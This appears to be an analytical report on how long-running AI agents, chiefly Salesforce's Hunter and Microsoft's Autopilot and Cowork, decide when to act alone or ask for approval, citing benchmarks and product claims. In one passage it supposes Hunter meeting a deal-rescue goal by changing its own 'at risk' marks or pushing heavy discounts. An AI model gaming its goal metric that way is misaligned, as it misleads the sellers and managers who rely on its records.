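To apply the rule, the agent has to estimate p. Suppose it is 99% confident in guesses that are right only 85% of the time. With $400 at stake, it calculates an expected loss of $4, which is less than the $5 cost of asking, so it buys. The true expected loss is $60. Such overconfidence is a real possibility, since the models Tsvilodub and colleagues tested put more probability on their chosen flight than the ideal reasoner did.

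L is also a guess about the user. The ticket price is easy to look up, but a low fare does not make up for arriving too late for a wedding. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) uses simulated users who accept some trade-offs but also have deal-breakers. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) gives each member of a travelling group separate demands and milder preferences, so an agent booking for a couple has two sets to discover.

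Errors in p and L can have the same cause. An agent that doesn't know about the wedding will be too sure that the late flight is acceptable and will also underestimate the damage if it isn't, and better arithmetic can't correct either error. A user or a builder can reduce the risk with a fixed limit, such as requiring approval for any non-refundable ticket, however confident the agent is.

Finally, the user's answer may not settle which booking is best. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule that allows for this. The agent estimates how likely each possible answer is and how good the best booking would be after it. The value of the question is the average of those booking values, weighted by likelihood, minus the value of the best booking now. The agent asks the question when that value exceeds c. If an answer would remove only half of the expected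 loss, the threshold in the $400 case falls from 98.75% to 97.5%.

Dong and colleagues had language models make these estimates in four kinds of task. In one, the agent saw a user's choices over five rounds of flights and could ask questions before predicting the next choice. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was very high. At the highest penalty in a guessing game, the method still asked too many questions and scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals and less so for medical diagnosis.

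A badly chosen question can make the result worse. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, gave a customer-service agent a small model that asked clarifying questions. Without it, the agent succeeded on 14.3% of airline tasks. Success fell to 8.0% when the researchers trained the small model to ask questions that another model rated highly, and rose to 17.3% when they rewarded questions for revealing the user's actual goal. With only 50 airline tasks, that gain is one or two extra successes per run, but the results suggest that rewarding questions for sounding good can do harm.

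### UserBench

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can find out what a traveller wants during a conversation. Researchers from Salesforce AI Research and the University of Illinois built more than 400 test scenarios involving flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. GPT-4o played the user and began by giving only the basic details of the trip. It revealed preferences only indirectly, either when the agent asked a relevant question or after several turns without progress. A user who wanted a direct flight might say "I always keep my schedule packed tight" and mention keeping transit time short.

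For each part of the trip, the agent searched a list that mixed suitable options with ten unsuitable ones and five that were incomplete or irrelevant. It scored 1 for choosing the best option with price considered, 0.8 for another suitable one, and 0 for anything else. A conversation could last up to 20 turns.

GPT-4o had the highest score of the 11 models, at 0.329, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.317 and Claude 4 Sonnet at 0.307. The models were much better at using the search tool than at asking useful questions, and none uncovered more than about 26% of the preferences by asking. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most but came third, so its choices did not reflect all the preferences it had found. Longer conversations did not reliably help, and few agents asked too many questions.

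Several preferences about one item were harder to handle than the same number spread over several items. Booking a flight is the harder case, because preferences about time, price, stops and baggage rules all apply to a single ticket.

The agents that Qian and colleagues tested had a harder task than the agent with the Lisbon errand, because they couldn't search a calendar or old receipts. The test was easier in another way, because asking a question only used up a turn. The scores therefore show that the models missed much of what the users wanted, but not which questions would have been worth interrupting a user to ask.

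These models were from mid-2025. *UserRL* (2025) has since turned UserBench into a training environment called TravelGym, and *InfoPO* (2026) reports results on it. A high score from a model trained in TravelGym would be weaker evidence that it can understand a real traveller.

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 newer models in June 2026 on 153 conversations with 570 user messages. After each message, the agent had to produce a plan, ask a question, or report that no plan could meet the requirements. The models still made wrong choices among these, and often lost track of earlier requirements as the conversation went on. Gemma 4 31B, a lightweight model, was the best at choosing the right kind of response, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best at keeping earlier requirements. An agent that works for weeks needs both skills, which evidently don't always go together.

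### Asking, shortlists, holds and stated assumptions

Asking is only one way to deal with an open point. Suppose again that it is eleven at night, the agent is 90% sure of its choice, and a wrong non-refundable ticket would cost $400. Waiting until morning still has an expected cost of $18. Suppose also that a question or a note takes $5 worth of the user's attention, a shortlist takes $10 worth, and a fully refundable ticket costs $30 more. If the agent secures the wrong flight overnight, the fare for the right one may rise by morning, which adds about $2 to the expected cost (10% of $18).

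| What the agent does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Buys the non-refundable ticket | $40 |
| Asks, then buys in the morning | $5 + $18 = $23 |
| Sends a shortlist, then buys in the morning | $10 + $18 = $28 |
| Buys a refundable ticket and states its assumptions | $30 + $5 + $2 = $37 |
| Puts a free hold on the flight and asks | $5 + $2 = $7 |

With these invented prices, a free hold is easily the best choice. It locks in the fare while the user sleeps, and a wrong guess by the agent costs little. But not every airline offers free holds, and a hold may expire before the user replies.

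A shortlist takes more of the user's attention than one question, but it can reveal a gap in the instructions that the agent didn't know about. A user who sees three flights that all land on Tuesday morning may realise that the conference registration is on Monday. In UserBench, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.329 to 0.710 when it could suggest several options for each part of the trip, even though it uncovered fewer of the user's preferences (15% instead of 27%). The improvement came largely from covering more possibilities, and the scoring counted the best option on the list, as if the user would always spot it. A real user has to compare the flights, and a long list leaves them with most of the work.

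Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. A booking agent could do the same by booking the outbound flight and letting the user choose the return, if two separate tickets don't cost much more.

Stating assumptions and going ahead suits details that are easy to change. "I chose an aisle seat, as on your last trips" takes a second to read, and the user can correct it later. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket based on a wrong assumption, the user learns of the mistake too late to get the money back. Even with a refundable ticket, the user has to read the note before the refund period ends.

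Whether the agent should buy a refundable ticket also depends on what the user meant by "book". If the user wanted only a proposal, the agent has charged their card for something they didn't request, even if the money is later refunded. A free hold is a reasonable first step under either meaning. Before paying, the agent can show an approval prompt with the exact flight, price and refund terms, so the user can correct a wrong guess before any money is spent.

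## Salesforce: Agentforce and the sales agent Hunter

Salesforce is best known for customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to keep records of their customers, sales and support cases. Agentforce is its platform for agents that read and change those records. Salesforce has built a sales agent, called Hunter, that works on dozens of deals for weeks. Such an agent would produce far more approval prompts than a booking agent, which can ask a traveller to approve a single flight, so someone has to decide in advance which actions need approval.

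### How an Agentforce agent handles a request

Agentforce's Atlas Reasoning Engine interprets a request and picks the next action. Nyberg and Mui, in *Inside the Brain of Agentforce*, list five attributes of an agent on the platform: its role, the data it can use, the actions it can take, the guardrails that restrict those actions, and the channel in which it operates.

Suppose a shoe shop uses Agentforce, and a customer writes, "My boots arrived with a broken zip. Can I get my money back?" Atlas first matches the message to one of the areas of work that the shop has defined, such as returns, deliveries or account details. Salesforce originally called these areas "topics". Each area has its own instructions and list of permitted actions. Once Atlas selects returns, the model can look up the customer's order, check the date and issue a refund. It can't change the delivery address, because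 the shop has put that action in a different area.

Salesforce customers can turn their existing automations into actions for an agent. The shop's refund action may therefore be the same automated sequence that its human staff start with a button, including any built-in checks.

Dividing the work this way limits the harm from a bad choice, but it makes the first match important. If Atlas files "My boots never came and I want my money back" under deliveries, the agent can't use the refund action and may offer to trace a parcel that the customer no longer wants. A clarifying question would take little time here, because the customer is in the chat.

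According to Gupta in *How the Atlas Reasoning Engine Powers Agentforce*, an earlier Salesforce assistant wrote a plan and carried out the steps one by one, but could not ask the user to redirect it if the plan was wrong. Salesforce tested that assistant with thousands of its own salespeople, and Gupta writes that the problems they ran into led to Agentforce.

Salesforce claims large gains for Atlas. Nyberg and Mui report that in early customer-service pilots, Atlas doubled the relevance of responses and increased accuracy by 33% compared with competitors' products and systems that customers had built themselves. They don't give the accuracy itself, so it could have risen from 30% to 40% or from 60% to 80%. A shop would treat an agent with 40% accuracy very differently from one with 80%.

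### Agent Script and the return of fixed rules

The shop probably wants every refund to follow the same policy. Putting the policy in the model's instructions makes the model likely, but not certain, to follow it each time. If the model applies it correctly 99% of the time and the shop gets 10,000 refund requests a month, about 100 customers a month will get the wrong result.

heise online's *Salesforce Agentforce 360* describes this unpredictability as one of the biggest problems with language models in companies. Salesforce's answer is "hybrid reasoning", in which the model interprets the request and fixed logic carries out the process. Companies write the fixed part in Agent Script, an open-source language that Salesforce developed. The shop might divide a refund like this:

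| Step | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Recognise that the customer wants a refund | Model |
| Check the customer's identity before opening the order | Fixed rule |
| Decide whether a broken zip is a defect | Model |
| Refund defective items that cost up to $100 and arrived within the last 30 days | Fixed rule |
| Pass every other request to a member of staff | Fixed rule |
| Write the reply | Model |

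Agent Script partly reverses Salesforce's earlier direction by bringing back conditional statements for decisions that must come out the same way every time. In the interview about Atlas, Phil Mui of Salesforce AI Research said that programming agents with such statements was labour-intensive and hard to scale. But they also help with auditing. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*, observes that a system that reasons freely is hard to audit, and that Salesforce promotes its supply-chain agent, Marshall, as keeping a record of every action.

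A fixed rule still depends on the information the model gives it. If the model counts a worn-down heel as a defect, the rule will reliably refund a customer who isn't owed a refund. Rules, like contracts, can also have gaps. If a customer returns two $90 pairs, each is under the $100 limit, so the agent refunds $180, although the shop may have meant $100 per customer. Agent Script makes the agent consistent, but someone at the shop still has to notice the gap.

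### A runtime for goals that last weeks

On 11 September 2026, Salesforce announced seven ready-made agents and a runtime on which an agent can pursue a goal for days or weeks. Six were available immediately. The seventh, Hunter, was the first to use the runtime and was in a pilot, and Salesforce planned to release it in November. *Salesforce's Hunter agent gets Demandbase intent data with no extra contract* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Hunter was still in the pilot on 18 October. It is unclear whether Salesforce released it in November as planned. The company also plans to move more of its agents onto the runtime and eventually let customers build their own.

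According to Salesforce, the runtime has three main parts: memory, durable execution and "dynamic steering" (Gibson, 2026, *Salesforce expands Agentforce with portfolio of AI agents*).

Hunter's memory preserves context and progress between sessions. It is attached to the customer records, not to a chat window, according to Salesforce's *Meet Hunter, Your New Outbound Sales Agent*. A colleague who takes over an account could therefore continue where the previous seller left off. But mistakes can persist too. If Hunter misreads a call and records that the buyer has no budget until spring, it may leave the account alone for months, even though nobody at the company decided that it should.

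Durable execution serves the same purpose here as in the stock-ordering design. Salesforce says it also lets the agent "course-correct as circumstances change", but that depends on the model recognising that new facts affect the plan.

Dynamic steering changes the agent's behaviour in response to an individual user's feedback. That feedback can be as vague as the original instruction. A seller who writes "Stop chasing Northgate" may want the agent to stop for this week, until Northgate replies, or for good. If two sellers share the account, the agent also has to work out whether the request applies to the other seller, who may be waiting for Northgate's answer.

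Salesforce says Hunter also studies the patterns behind a company's strongest deals, using customer records, conversations, training material and sellers' activity, so that customers can avoid weeks of configuration. But past deals can mislead an agent. The best seller may simply have had the best accounts, so copying that person's habits won't reproduce the results. And if sellers have often closed deals with a discount in the last week of the quarter, an agent could learn to do the same, even if management wants the practice to end.

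### From "rescue my at-risk deals" to a plan

In Salesforce's example, a seller asks Hunter to rescue their at-risk deals before the end of the quarter. Hunter turns this into a measurable goal and plans the tasks, the tools and context they require, and which steps need the seller's approval. Salesforce gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose it is 1 December and the seller has 40 open deals. Eight buyers haven't replied for three weeks, five deals are expected to be signed in January, and three buyers have lost the manager who wanted the product. Any of these groups could be the at-risk deals. If the company already gives each deal a risk score, Hunter can look it up. Otherwise it should show the seller a list and ask whether it is right, because a wrong list would waste most of the month's work and the seller can correct it in a minute.

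"Rescue" is also ambiguous, since it may mean getting a silent buyer to talk again or getting a signature. Suppose Hunter picks the eight silent buyers and sets itself the goal of $250,000 in signed contracts by 31 December. It could reach that figure in ways that might leave the company worse off, such as offering large discounts or pressing a buyer to sign a small contract now when they would have signed a bigger one in January.

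A goal that relies on Salesforce records has another weakness, because Hunter can create and update the records of possible sales, which Salesforce calls opportunities. If the goal were to reduce the number of deals marked "at risk", Hunter could meet it by changing the marks, perhaps in good faith after reading an email too optimistically. Signed contracts are harder to misjudge. With either kind of goal, the seller should see it before the work starts, since every later step depends on it.

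A cautious company might then divide the plan as follows:

| Step | Approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the emails and call notes for the eight deals | No | Changes nothing |
| Draft a follow-up to each buyer | No | Nobody outside sees a draft |
| Send a routine follow-up to a known contact | At first | The seller can relax this once the drafts are reliably good |
| Write to the contact's boss | Yes | It may offend the contact |
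| Offer a 10% discount | Yes, perhaps from a manager | It costs money and is hard to withdraw |
| Mark a deal as lost | Yes | Colleagues may stop working on it |

Salesforce says on Hunter's product page that emails, proposals and other steps a customer would see "can require rep approval", and that every action is logged. The word "can" means that a company may also let Hunter send messages without approval.

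A reasonable first test for whether an agent should act alone is whether the action reaches a customer, because the agent can't take back an email it has sent. But this test misclassifies some actions. Confirming a meeting time is nearly always harmless, even though it reaches the customer. Marking a deal as lost is internal, but it can lower the sales forecast that managers use to plan.

Asking about every message would also be expensive, since six messages to each of eight buyers would mean 48 questions in a month. Under the rule from the flight example, Hunter should ask only when the expected loss from acting alone is greater than the cost of a question, again $5. If a routine follow-up has a 5% chance of being unsuitable and an unsuitable one does $40 of damage, the expected loss is $2 and Hunter should send it. If a discount has the same 5% chance of being a mistake but the mistake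 would cost $4,000, the expected loss is $200 and Hunter should ask.

Whether an agent should ask for approval depends as much on the size of the deal as on the type of action. A poorly judged follow-up to a buyer who is about to sign for $200,000 could cost the company thousands of dollars. A company that sets one approval rule for all follow-ups will get too many approval requests about small deals or too few about large ones.

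### Who sets the approval thresholds

Rijo points out that Salesforce did not specify in its announcement how customers configure the guardrails or how approval thresholds are set. Salesforce partly answers this on its product page, where it says that each company configures the permissions, business rules and approval settings. According to the announcement, however, Hunter determines while planning when it can act alone and when it needs the seller.

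These descriptions are compatible if the company sets outer limits and Hunter decides when to ask within those limits. Salesforce's statement that every agent operates within the customer's rules and permissions supports this reading. Hunter would still have to use a good deal of judgement. For example, if a company requires approval only for discounts and proposals, Hunter has to recognise for itself that a message to the contact's boss is delicate.

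A seller who has clicked through 30 prompts may tell Hunter, "Stop asking me about follow-ups". An agent that adapts to its user would comply, but the seller may have no authority to waive an approval that the company requires. It is safest for the harness to enforce the company's limits separately, so that nothing a seller writes to the model can change them. The seller's feedback could then make Hunter ask more often than the company requires, but never less often.

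Salesforce says the same guardrails apply when sellers use Hunter from Slack, Microsoft Teams or Claude. It made a similar promise in December for ChatGPTforce, a plugin that connects ChatGPT to Salesforce data. Desiree Motamedi, a Salesforce marketing executive, told reporters that a company's existing permissions and controls "carry through" (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). If this works as described, a seller can't avoid an approval by switching to another app.

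A job that lasts for weeks raises questions that a short chat would not. Suppose the seller approves a plan on 1 December that includes "offer a discount where needed". By 20 December a buyer wants 15%, and it is unclear whether the seller's approval covers that. If the seller is on holiday, waiting for an answer may lose the deal, while going ahead would commit the company to a price nobody has approved. An approved discount range would help here too, and a manager could also name a colleague to answer when the seller is away.

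Rijo also notes that Salesforce did not explain what Hunter does when a customer record changes partway through a plan and the plan no longer fits. For example, Hunter might draft an offer on Monday, and on Tuesday the seller might agree a different price by phone and enter it in Salesforce. Rechecking the record just before sending the offer, like the price check in the bracket example, would catch the difference. If the seller forgot to enter the new price, only an approval prompt would give them a chance to stop the old offer.

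### What the adoption figures measure

Salesforce's main usage figure is the Agentic Work Unit. The company reported 7.2 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, compared with 4 billion for an earlier period under a restated measure, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines a unit as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent", but its examples (processing a prompt, completing a chain of reasoning and invoking a tool) are much smaller than most people's idea of a task.

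By that definition, Hunter's work on a single deal could produce dozens of units, whether or not the buyer signs. An agent that needs three searches to find a contract could produce more units than one that finds it immediately. Robert Kramer of the analyst firm Moor Insights and Strategy makes a similar criticism in an article on longform.social, where he says a triggered workflow counts even if the agent resolved the issue wrongly. Futurum Group, another analyst firm, also notes that the unit measures completed tasks, not business outcomes.

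The count also covers activity across Salesforce's products, including the workplace chat service Slack. Hunter was still in its pilot two weeks before the quarter ended. The 7.2 billion units are therefore evidence that businesses use Salesforce's AI features heavily, but they provide almost no information about agents that work for weeks.

Salesforce had reached 9,500 paid Agentforce deals by December 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025). Salesforce later put Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the subscription income it expects to repeat each year, at about $1.2 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and more than $1.5 billion in the second. A larger figure of about $3.9 billion also includes Data 360, a separate data product.

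Salesforce's results of 2 December 2026 gave no separate revenue figure for Agentforce, though the company had reported one for the previous four quarters. Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, notes that Salesforce increasingly bundles agents into its ordinary licences, which makes their revenue harder to separate. The missing figure does not prove that revenue fell, and on the results call chief executive Marc Benioff described "incredible acceleration in adoption and consumption" of the company's AI products. But bundling makes future sales weaker evidence of demand for agents, since a company may buy the licence for other reasons and never switch the agent on.

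### How reliable the agents are

Salesforce also publishes results from individual customers. It says its help agent fully resolves half of the chat inquiries at Engine, and that Hunter built 60% of the sales pipeline at Perk. A pipeline consists of deals that a company hopes to win, so the Perk figure does not measure how many buyers signed. It also does not show how many of those deals Perk's own staff would have found anyway.

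Any claim that Hunter rescued deals would have the same problem, because some buyers who go silent come back without help. A company could test Hunter by randomly assigning it half of the at-risk deals, leaving the rest to the sellers' usual routine, and comparing signed revenue, discounts and complaints at the end of the quarter.

Salesforce researchers have published more careful evidence, although it concerns language models in general and not Hunter. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 19 kinds of business task in sales, customer service and price quoting. The leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time when the whole request came in one message, but about 35% of the time when they had to exchange several messages with a simulated user.

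The agents did best at defined workflows, where the top ones completed more than 83% of single-message requests. They were worst at confidentiality and almost never withheld information that was not for the person asking. Explicit instructions to protect it helped, but often reduced success on the task itself. Fixed permissions are clearly better than instructions for confidentiality, because a model can't reveal a record that the harness blocks it from opening.

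The models tested dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. The test also didn't include the fixed rules that a company can add with Agent Script. Those rules would help more with the workflows than with the conversations. But an agent told to rescue at-risk deals would rely heavily on conversation, because the seller may be the only one who knows which deals are worth saving and at what price.

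## Microsoft: Copilot Cowork and Autopilot

While Salesforce's Hunter works on sales deals, Microsoft is building agents for general office work, such as arranging meetings, preparing documents and filing expenses. They run inside Microsoft 365, a suite that includes Outlook for email and calendars, Teams for chat and calls, and OneDrive for files. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for the suite.

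In March 2026, Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, an agent that takes on a task and returns the finished result. In June it introduced Scout, an always-on personal agent. It renamed Scout "Autopilot" in September (Constantin 2026, *‘A new OS for work’*) and began releasing it to early-access customers on 17 November.

### One task or a standing goal

A Cowork task, such as preparing a briefing for a client meeting, ends when the briefing is ready. Autopilot takes standing goals. Microsoft's examples include keeping a procurement process on track and staying ahead of commitments, neither of which has an obvious end. *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (Quickenden, 2026) describes this as a shift from delegating work to giving an AI "ongoing responsibilities".

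With a standing goal, the agent also has to choose the tasks. If a user tells Autopilot to keep an order of 50 laptops on track and the supplier misses a delivery date, the agent could tell the user, remind the supplier, or ask a competitor for a quote. All three would serve the goal, but the user may not want the supplier to hear that the company is considering other sellers. The goal does little to limit the agent because almost anything involving the supplier, the budget or the laptops could be part of keeping the order on track, whereas it is fairly easy to say which actions are part of writing a briefing.

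The agent must also judge when a problem deserves the user's attention. One late reply from the supplier is probably routine, but a third may mean that new staff will start work without computers. If the user moves to another team in January and forgets about the standing goal, the agent may keep chasing the supplier about an order the user no longer handles. The user can prevent this by adding an end point to the goal, such as "until the laptops arrive".

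### How Cowork carries out a task

Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* gives the example of cleaning up a calendar. Cowork reads the user's schedule, asks what they want to prioritise, and flags conflicts and low-value meetings. It then proposes changes. Once the user approves them, Cowork accepts, declines or moves meetings and adds time for focused work.

Cowork therefore asks a clarifying question before it makes a plan and shows an approval prompt before it changes anything. Both are useful because a calendar does not record how much a meeting matters. A weekly half-hour with a new colleague may have no agenda and look easy to drop, even though the user would keep it over everything else. If the user doesn't mention this when answering the question, they can still catch the mistake in the proposed changes.

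For longer jobs, Cowork turns the request into a plan and works through it in the background. Microsoft says the user can confirm progress, make changes or pause the work at checkpoints, and that Cowork asks for clarification when it needs it. The work runs in a protected cloud environment, so it continues when the user switches devices. When Microsoft announced Cowork, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, whose technology Microsoft built into its own product, ran on the user's device. Microsoft's Jared Spataro told Fortune (2026) that not working locally was "a feature, not a bug", because a local agent lacked access to company data in the cloud and raised security concerns.

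In its adoption guide, Microsoft says Cowork can see only what the user can see. Cowork pauses for confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending, sharing, posting and scheduling. Users can preview an action and see its risk level.

As with Hunter, a rule based on the type of action ignores the stakes, so a message about lunch needs the same confirmation as a price quote to a customer. The pauses would cause less delay if Cowork finished the research and drafting first, then presented all the emails together.

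The guide also recommends that each request include the outcome, the inputs, the final result, any constraints, and the actions the user wants to approve. For a team retreat, for example, a user should ask for a one-page briefing and a draft agenda rather than just for help. The user should also name the documents to use, say where to save the briefing, and tell Cowork to email the agenda to their direct reports but not to external attendees. The user reviews the email before it goes out.

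A request this detailed can still have gaps, but the fifth item lets users say in advance where they want to be consulted, even if they can't foresee the question.

### How Autopilot works

According to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026), each Autopilot has its own identity in Agent 365, the system companies use to track their agents. It runs on its own computing resources in the cloud, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is off. It can use Teams, Outlook and OneDrive, and plugins connect it to other business services. If a job requires a website, Autopilot can operate a browser on a remote computer.

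To set one up, a user names it and chooses from suggested goals. Autopilot then maps the user's commitments, collaborators and working patterns, proposes a plan, and starts once the user approves it. The user can correct wrong conclusions when reviewing the plan. For example, someone who has spent a month answering invoices at midnight may have been covering for a colleague, and would not want Autopilot to plan around those hours.

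Users can also set routines, such as a daily email on the status of a product launch. A routine specifies what to do and when, while a goal specifies a result and leaves the steps to the agent. Routines are more predictable, but they can still cause harm on an unusual day. Suppose the user learns at noon that the launch will slip by a month and plans to tell their manager first. If Autopilot mentions the delay in the routine email to 30 people at one o'clock, it will have followed the user's instructions when the user would have wanted it to wait.

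Microsoft says Autopilot brings in the user only for decisions that need them. It might flag a supplier's purchase order, along with the deadline for deciding and the actions the user can take. This is a good way to interrupt someone, because the user can see at once how urgent the decision is and what the choices are. However, while users can judge the decisions Autopilot flags, they may never learn about one it wrongly treated as too small to mention.

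Quickenden describes a stage demonstration in which an Autopilot called Sebastian drafted 40 replies to Teams messages and queued them by priority for the user to edit. Reviewing them at 15 seconds each would take ten minutes, and doing so at a convenient time would be much less disruptive than responding to 40 separate prompts. But while 15 seconds is enough to check a reply's tone, it is perhaps too short to check whether a date in it is right.

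### The expense report

Microsoft's demonstration of Autopilot filling out an expense report shows where an agent might pause. Autopilot finds receipts in the user's inbox, opens the company's expense website on a remote computer, and enters each cost as a line in the form. It checks with the user before submitting the form.

That is a sensible place to stop, because before submission the user can still change any line and nobody else has acted on the form. Submitting it claims company money in the user's name, and a false claim could get the user into trouble even if the agent made the mistake.

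How much the check helps depends on what the user sees. Suppose the inbox contains a hotel's booking confirmation and its final invoice, both for $420, and a receipt for a $180 dinner. Autopilot might claim the hotel twice, or describe the dinner as a client meeting when it was a birthday, since the receipt doesn't list who was there. If the prompt reads only "Submit 14 items for $2,310?", a busy user will probably say yes. A better prompt would show that two items have the same amount and that Autopilot guessed the dinner's purpose.

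Microsoft ran the demonstration itself and gave no success rate with it. The demonstration shows that Autopilot can complete the task, but an employer would also want to know how often its reports contain errors and how many of those errors users catch at the final check.

### Who decides how much Autopilot does alone

Three parties influence this, and they may want different things.

| Who | What they control | In the expense example |
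|---|---|---|
| User | Goals, routines and the initial plan | "File my expenses every Friday, but ask me about meals" |
| Organisation | Permissions and data-protection rules | Which mailboxes and websites the agent can use |
| Administrator | Who gets Autopilot, where it runs, and auto-approval | Possibly whether the agent must check before it submits |

Microsoft says administrators can decide "whether agent actions auto-approve", but its announcement does not give the default or list the actions that the setting covers. The check in the demonstration could come from the harness or from the model. If it is an approval prompt from the harness, turning on auto-approval may remove it. If the model produces it because of its training or the user's instructions, it may remain after that change, but nothing guarantees that it will appear every time.

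This matters because the administrator does not know each user's work. After complaints about constant prompts, an administrator may turn on auto-approval with calendar changes in mind and never think about expense claims. The user would bear the consequences and might not know that the setting had changed. Here too, users should be able to add approval requirements but not remove the company's. A separate setting for each type of action would also help, since a good reason to approve calendar changes automatically is little reason to do the same for payments.

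Administrators have reasons to be cautious about Autopilot, which grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. Constantin quotes Microsoft executive Jacob Andreou as saying that the autonomy and flexibility of a good long-running agent also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". When Microsoft (2026) introduced Scout, it said that agents could reach only approved resources and that sensitive actions "can require a human to sign off". The limit on resources is firm, but each company chooses whether to require sign-off.

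### What changes when the agent has its own account

Cowork acts on the user's behalf and with the user's permissions. If it sends an email, the recipient sees a message from the user and may never know that an agent was involved. Microsoft does keep records of Cowork's prompts and responses, so the company can investigate afterwards.

A separate identity makes it easier to tell the agent's actions from the user's and lets administrators switch the agent off. In its November update on Agent 365, Microsoft (2026) says companies can revoke an agent's access, apply security policies to it, and restrict a risky agent without locking out the employee. The controls also cover other vendors' agents, including those built on Salesforce's Agentforce. Companies have registered more than 50 million agents since Agent 365 launched in May, though that figure doesn't show how many are doing useful work.

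*Autopilots* (Baeke, 2026) is a developer's account of how such an identity works. Microsoft also uses the word "autopilot" for agents that companies build themselves. Baeke built one called DocHelper, which reads and summarises documents that colleagues send it. DocHelper has its own mailbox, Teams account and place in the organisation chart, and a human manager is responsible for it.

The agent gets its permissions in two steps. First, an administrator approves a template for that kind of agent, which sets the types of action every copy may take, such as reading mail. This approval doesn't give the agent access to any team's files. The manager then gives the individual agent access to particular sites and groups, as they would for a new colleague. If the template turns out to be unsafe, the administrator can block every copy at once.

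DocHelper needs to read only what people send it, so its account can have much narrower access than its manager's. A personal agent needs broader access. Autopilot has to search the user's inbox to find the receipts, and that inbox may also contain medical appointments and salary letters. A separate account makes the agent's use of those messages easier to trace, but doesn't by itself prevent the agent from reading them.

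Giving the agent its own account also doesn't establish what the agent may promise. If Autopilot writes to the laptop supplier, "We'll take another 20," the supplier may reasonably treat the message as an order from the company, even though it came from the agent's account. Other websites may not keep the agent's actions separate from the employee's. If the expense system has accounts only for employees, the agent will have to use the employee's login, and the system will record the claim as the employee's own work.

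### Requests from colleagues

Colleagues can mention a user's Autopilot in a Teams conversation. In Microsoft's demonstration, one mention leads it to draft a document about a decision and book a call for the group. This saves the user from relaying messages, but it also lets other people give the agent instructions.

Suppose Priya's Autopilot is in a conversation about a product launch, and her colleague Tom writes, "Move the launch to the 14th and tell the agency." Tom may be in charge of the date, or he may be making a suggestion that Priya would reject. The agent has permission to change the date and contact the agency, but it also needs to determine whether Tom can make this decision, and the answer may not be written down anywhere.

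A reasonable rule is that the agent does for colleagues what they could do for themselves, such as finding a free hour or drafting a summary of the conversation, and asks Priya before committing her to anything. It could draft the message to the agency and hold it for her approval. She could also approve a range in advance, for example by letting Tom move the date by up to a week.

Confidential information is harder to handle. Tom might ask the agent why Priya seems unsure about the launch, and the true answer may be in an email to her manager about a job offer elsewhere. Permissions control which messages the agent can open, but not whom it may tell about them. Microsoft said when it announced Scout that its data-protection rules apply before the agent sends or writes anything. This should help with documents that carry a confidentiality label, but an email about a job offer probably doesn't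 have one.

Relying on the model's discretion would be risky, because the older models tested in Salesforce's CRMArena-Pro did badly on confidentiality. A stricter harness could limit the agent to material that everyone in the conversation can already open. Priya's Autopilot then couldn't reveal her private notes in group conversations, but it would be less helpful there because it couldn't draw on them.

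### Agents that belong to a team

In October 2026, Microsoft announced new features for shared agents in Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom agents. *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) describes agents that belong to the organisation and remain in place when an employee changes jobs or leaves. They have their own accounts, a memory of the business process, and triggers that start work without a new prompt. A company could use one to handle incoming invoices.

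A personal agent can settle many open questions by learning its user's preferences, but a shared agent serves people whose preferences conflict. One accountant may want it to query every invoice that is $5 off, while another would rather just pay. If the agent learns from whoever corrected it last, suppliers will get different treatment from week to week. The company therefore has to set a policy on such matters.

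Baeke notes that a Copilot Studio agent has a single memory for everyone it works with. The whole team benefits when one person explains how a supplier formats its invoices, but the agent might also repeat what it was told about a colleague's sick leave to someone who asks why an approval is late. Baeke adds that these agents work only with people inside the company and can't use documents with protected sensitivity labels. Both limits reduce the damage an agent could do by repeating private information.

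When an agent's manager leaves the company, the agent also needs someone else to answer its questions. If it asks the former manager to approve an invoice, the invoice may go unpaid until the supplier complains. The company should therefore assign a new manager as part of the departure process.

### Availability and cost

Cowork was generally available by the end of July (Microsoft, *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*). It requires a Copilot licence, and companies also pay for usage with "Copilot Credits".

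Autopilot is at an earlier stage. *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026) reported that a private preview was due to open at the end of September. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) announced the November rollout to customers in Frontier, an early-access programme in which each company's administrators control who can take part. Most of these customers had therefore had access for less than three weeks by early December, although the agent's goals may last for months.

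Microsoft is the source for how Autopilot plans, flags decisions and checks with users, and Quickenden's account also describes what Microsoft showed on stage. Baeke's first-hand experience is with a custom agent, so it is good evidence of how the accounts and permissions work but weak evidence of how well Autopilot judges when to ask. A better test would compare teams with and without Autopilot on missed deadlines, unwanted actions and time spent answering questions.

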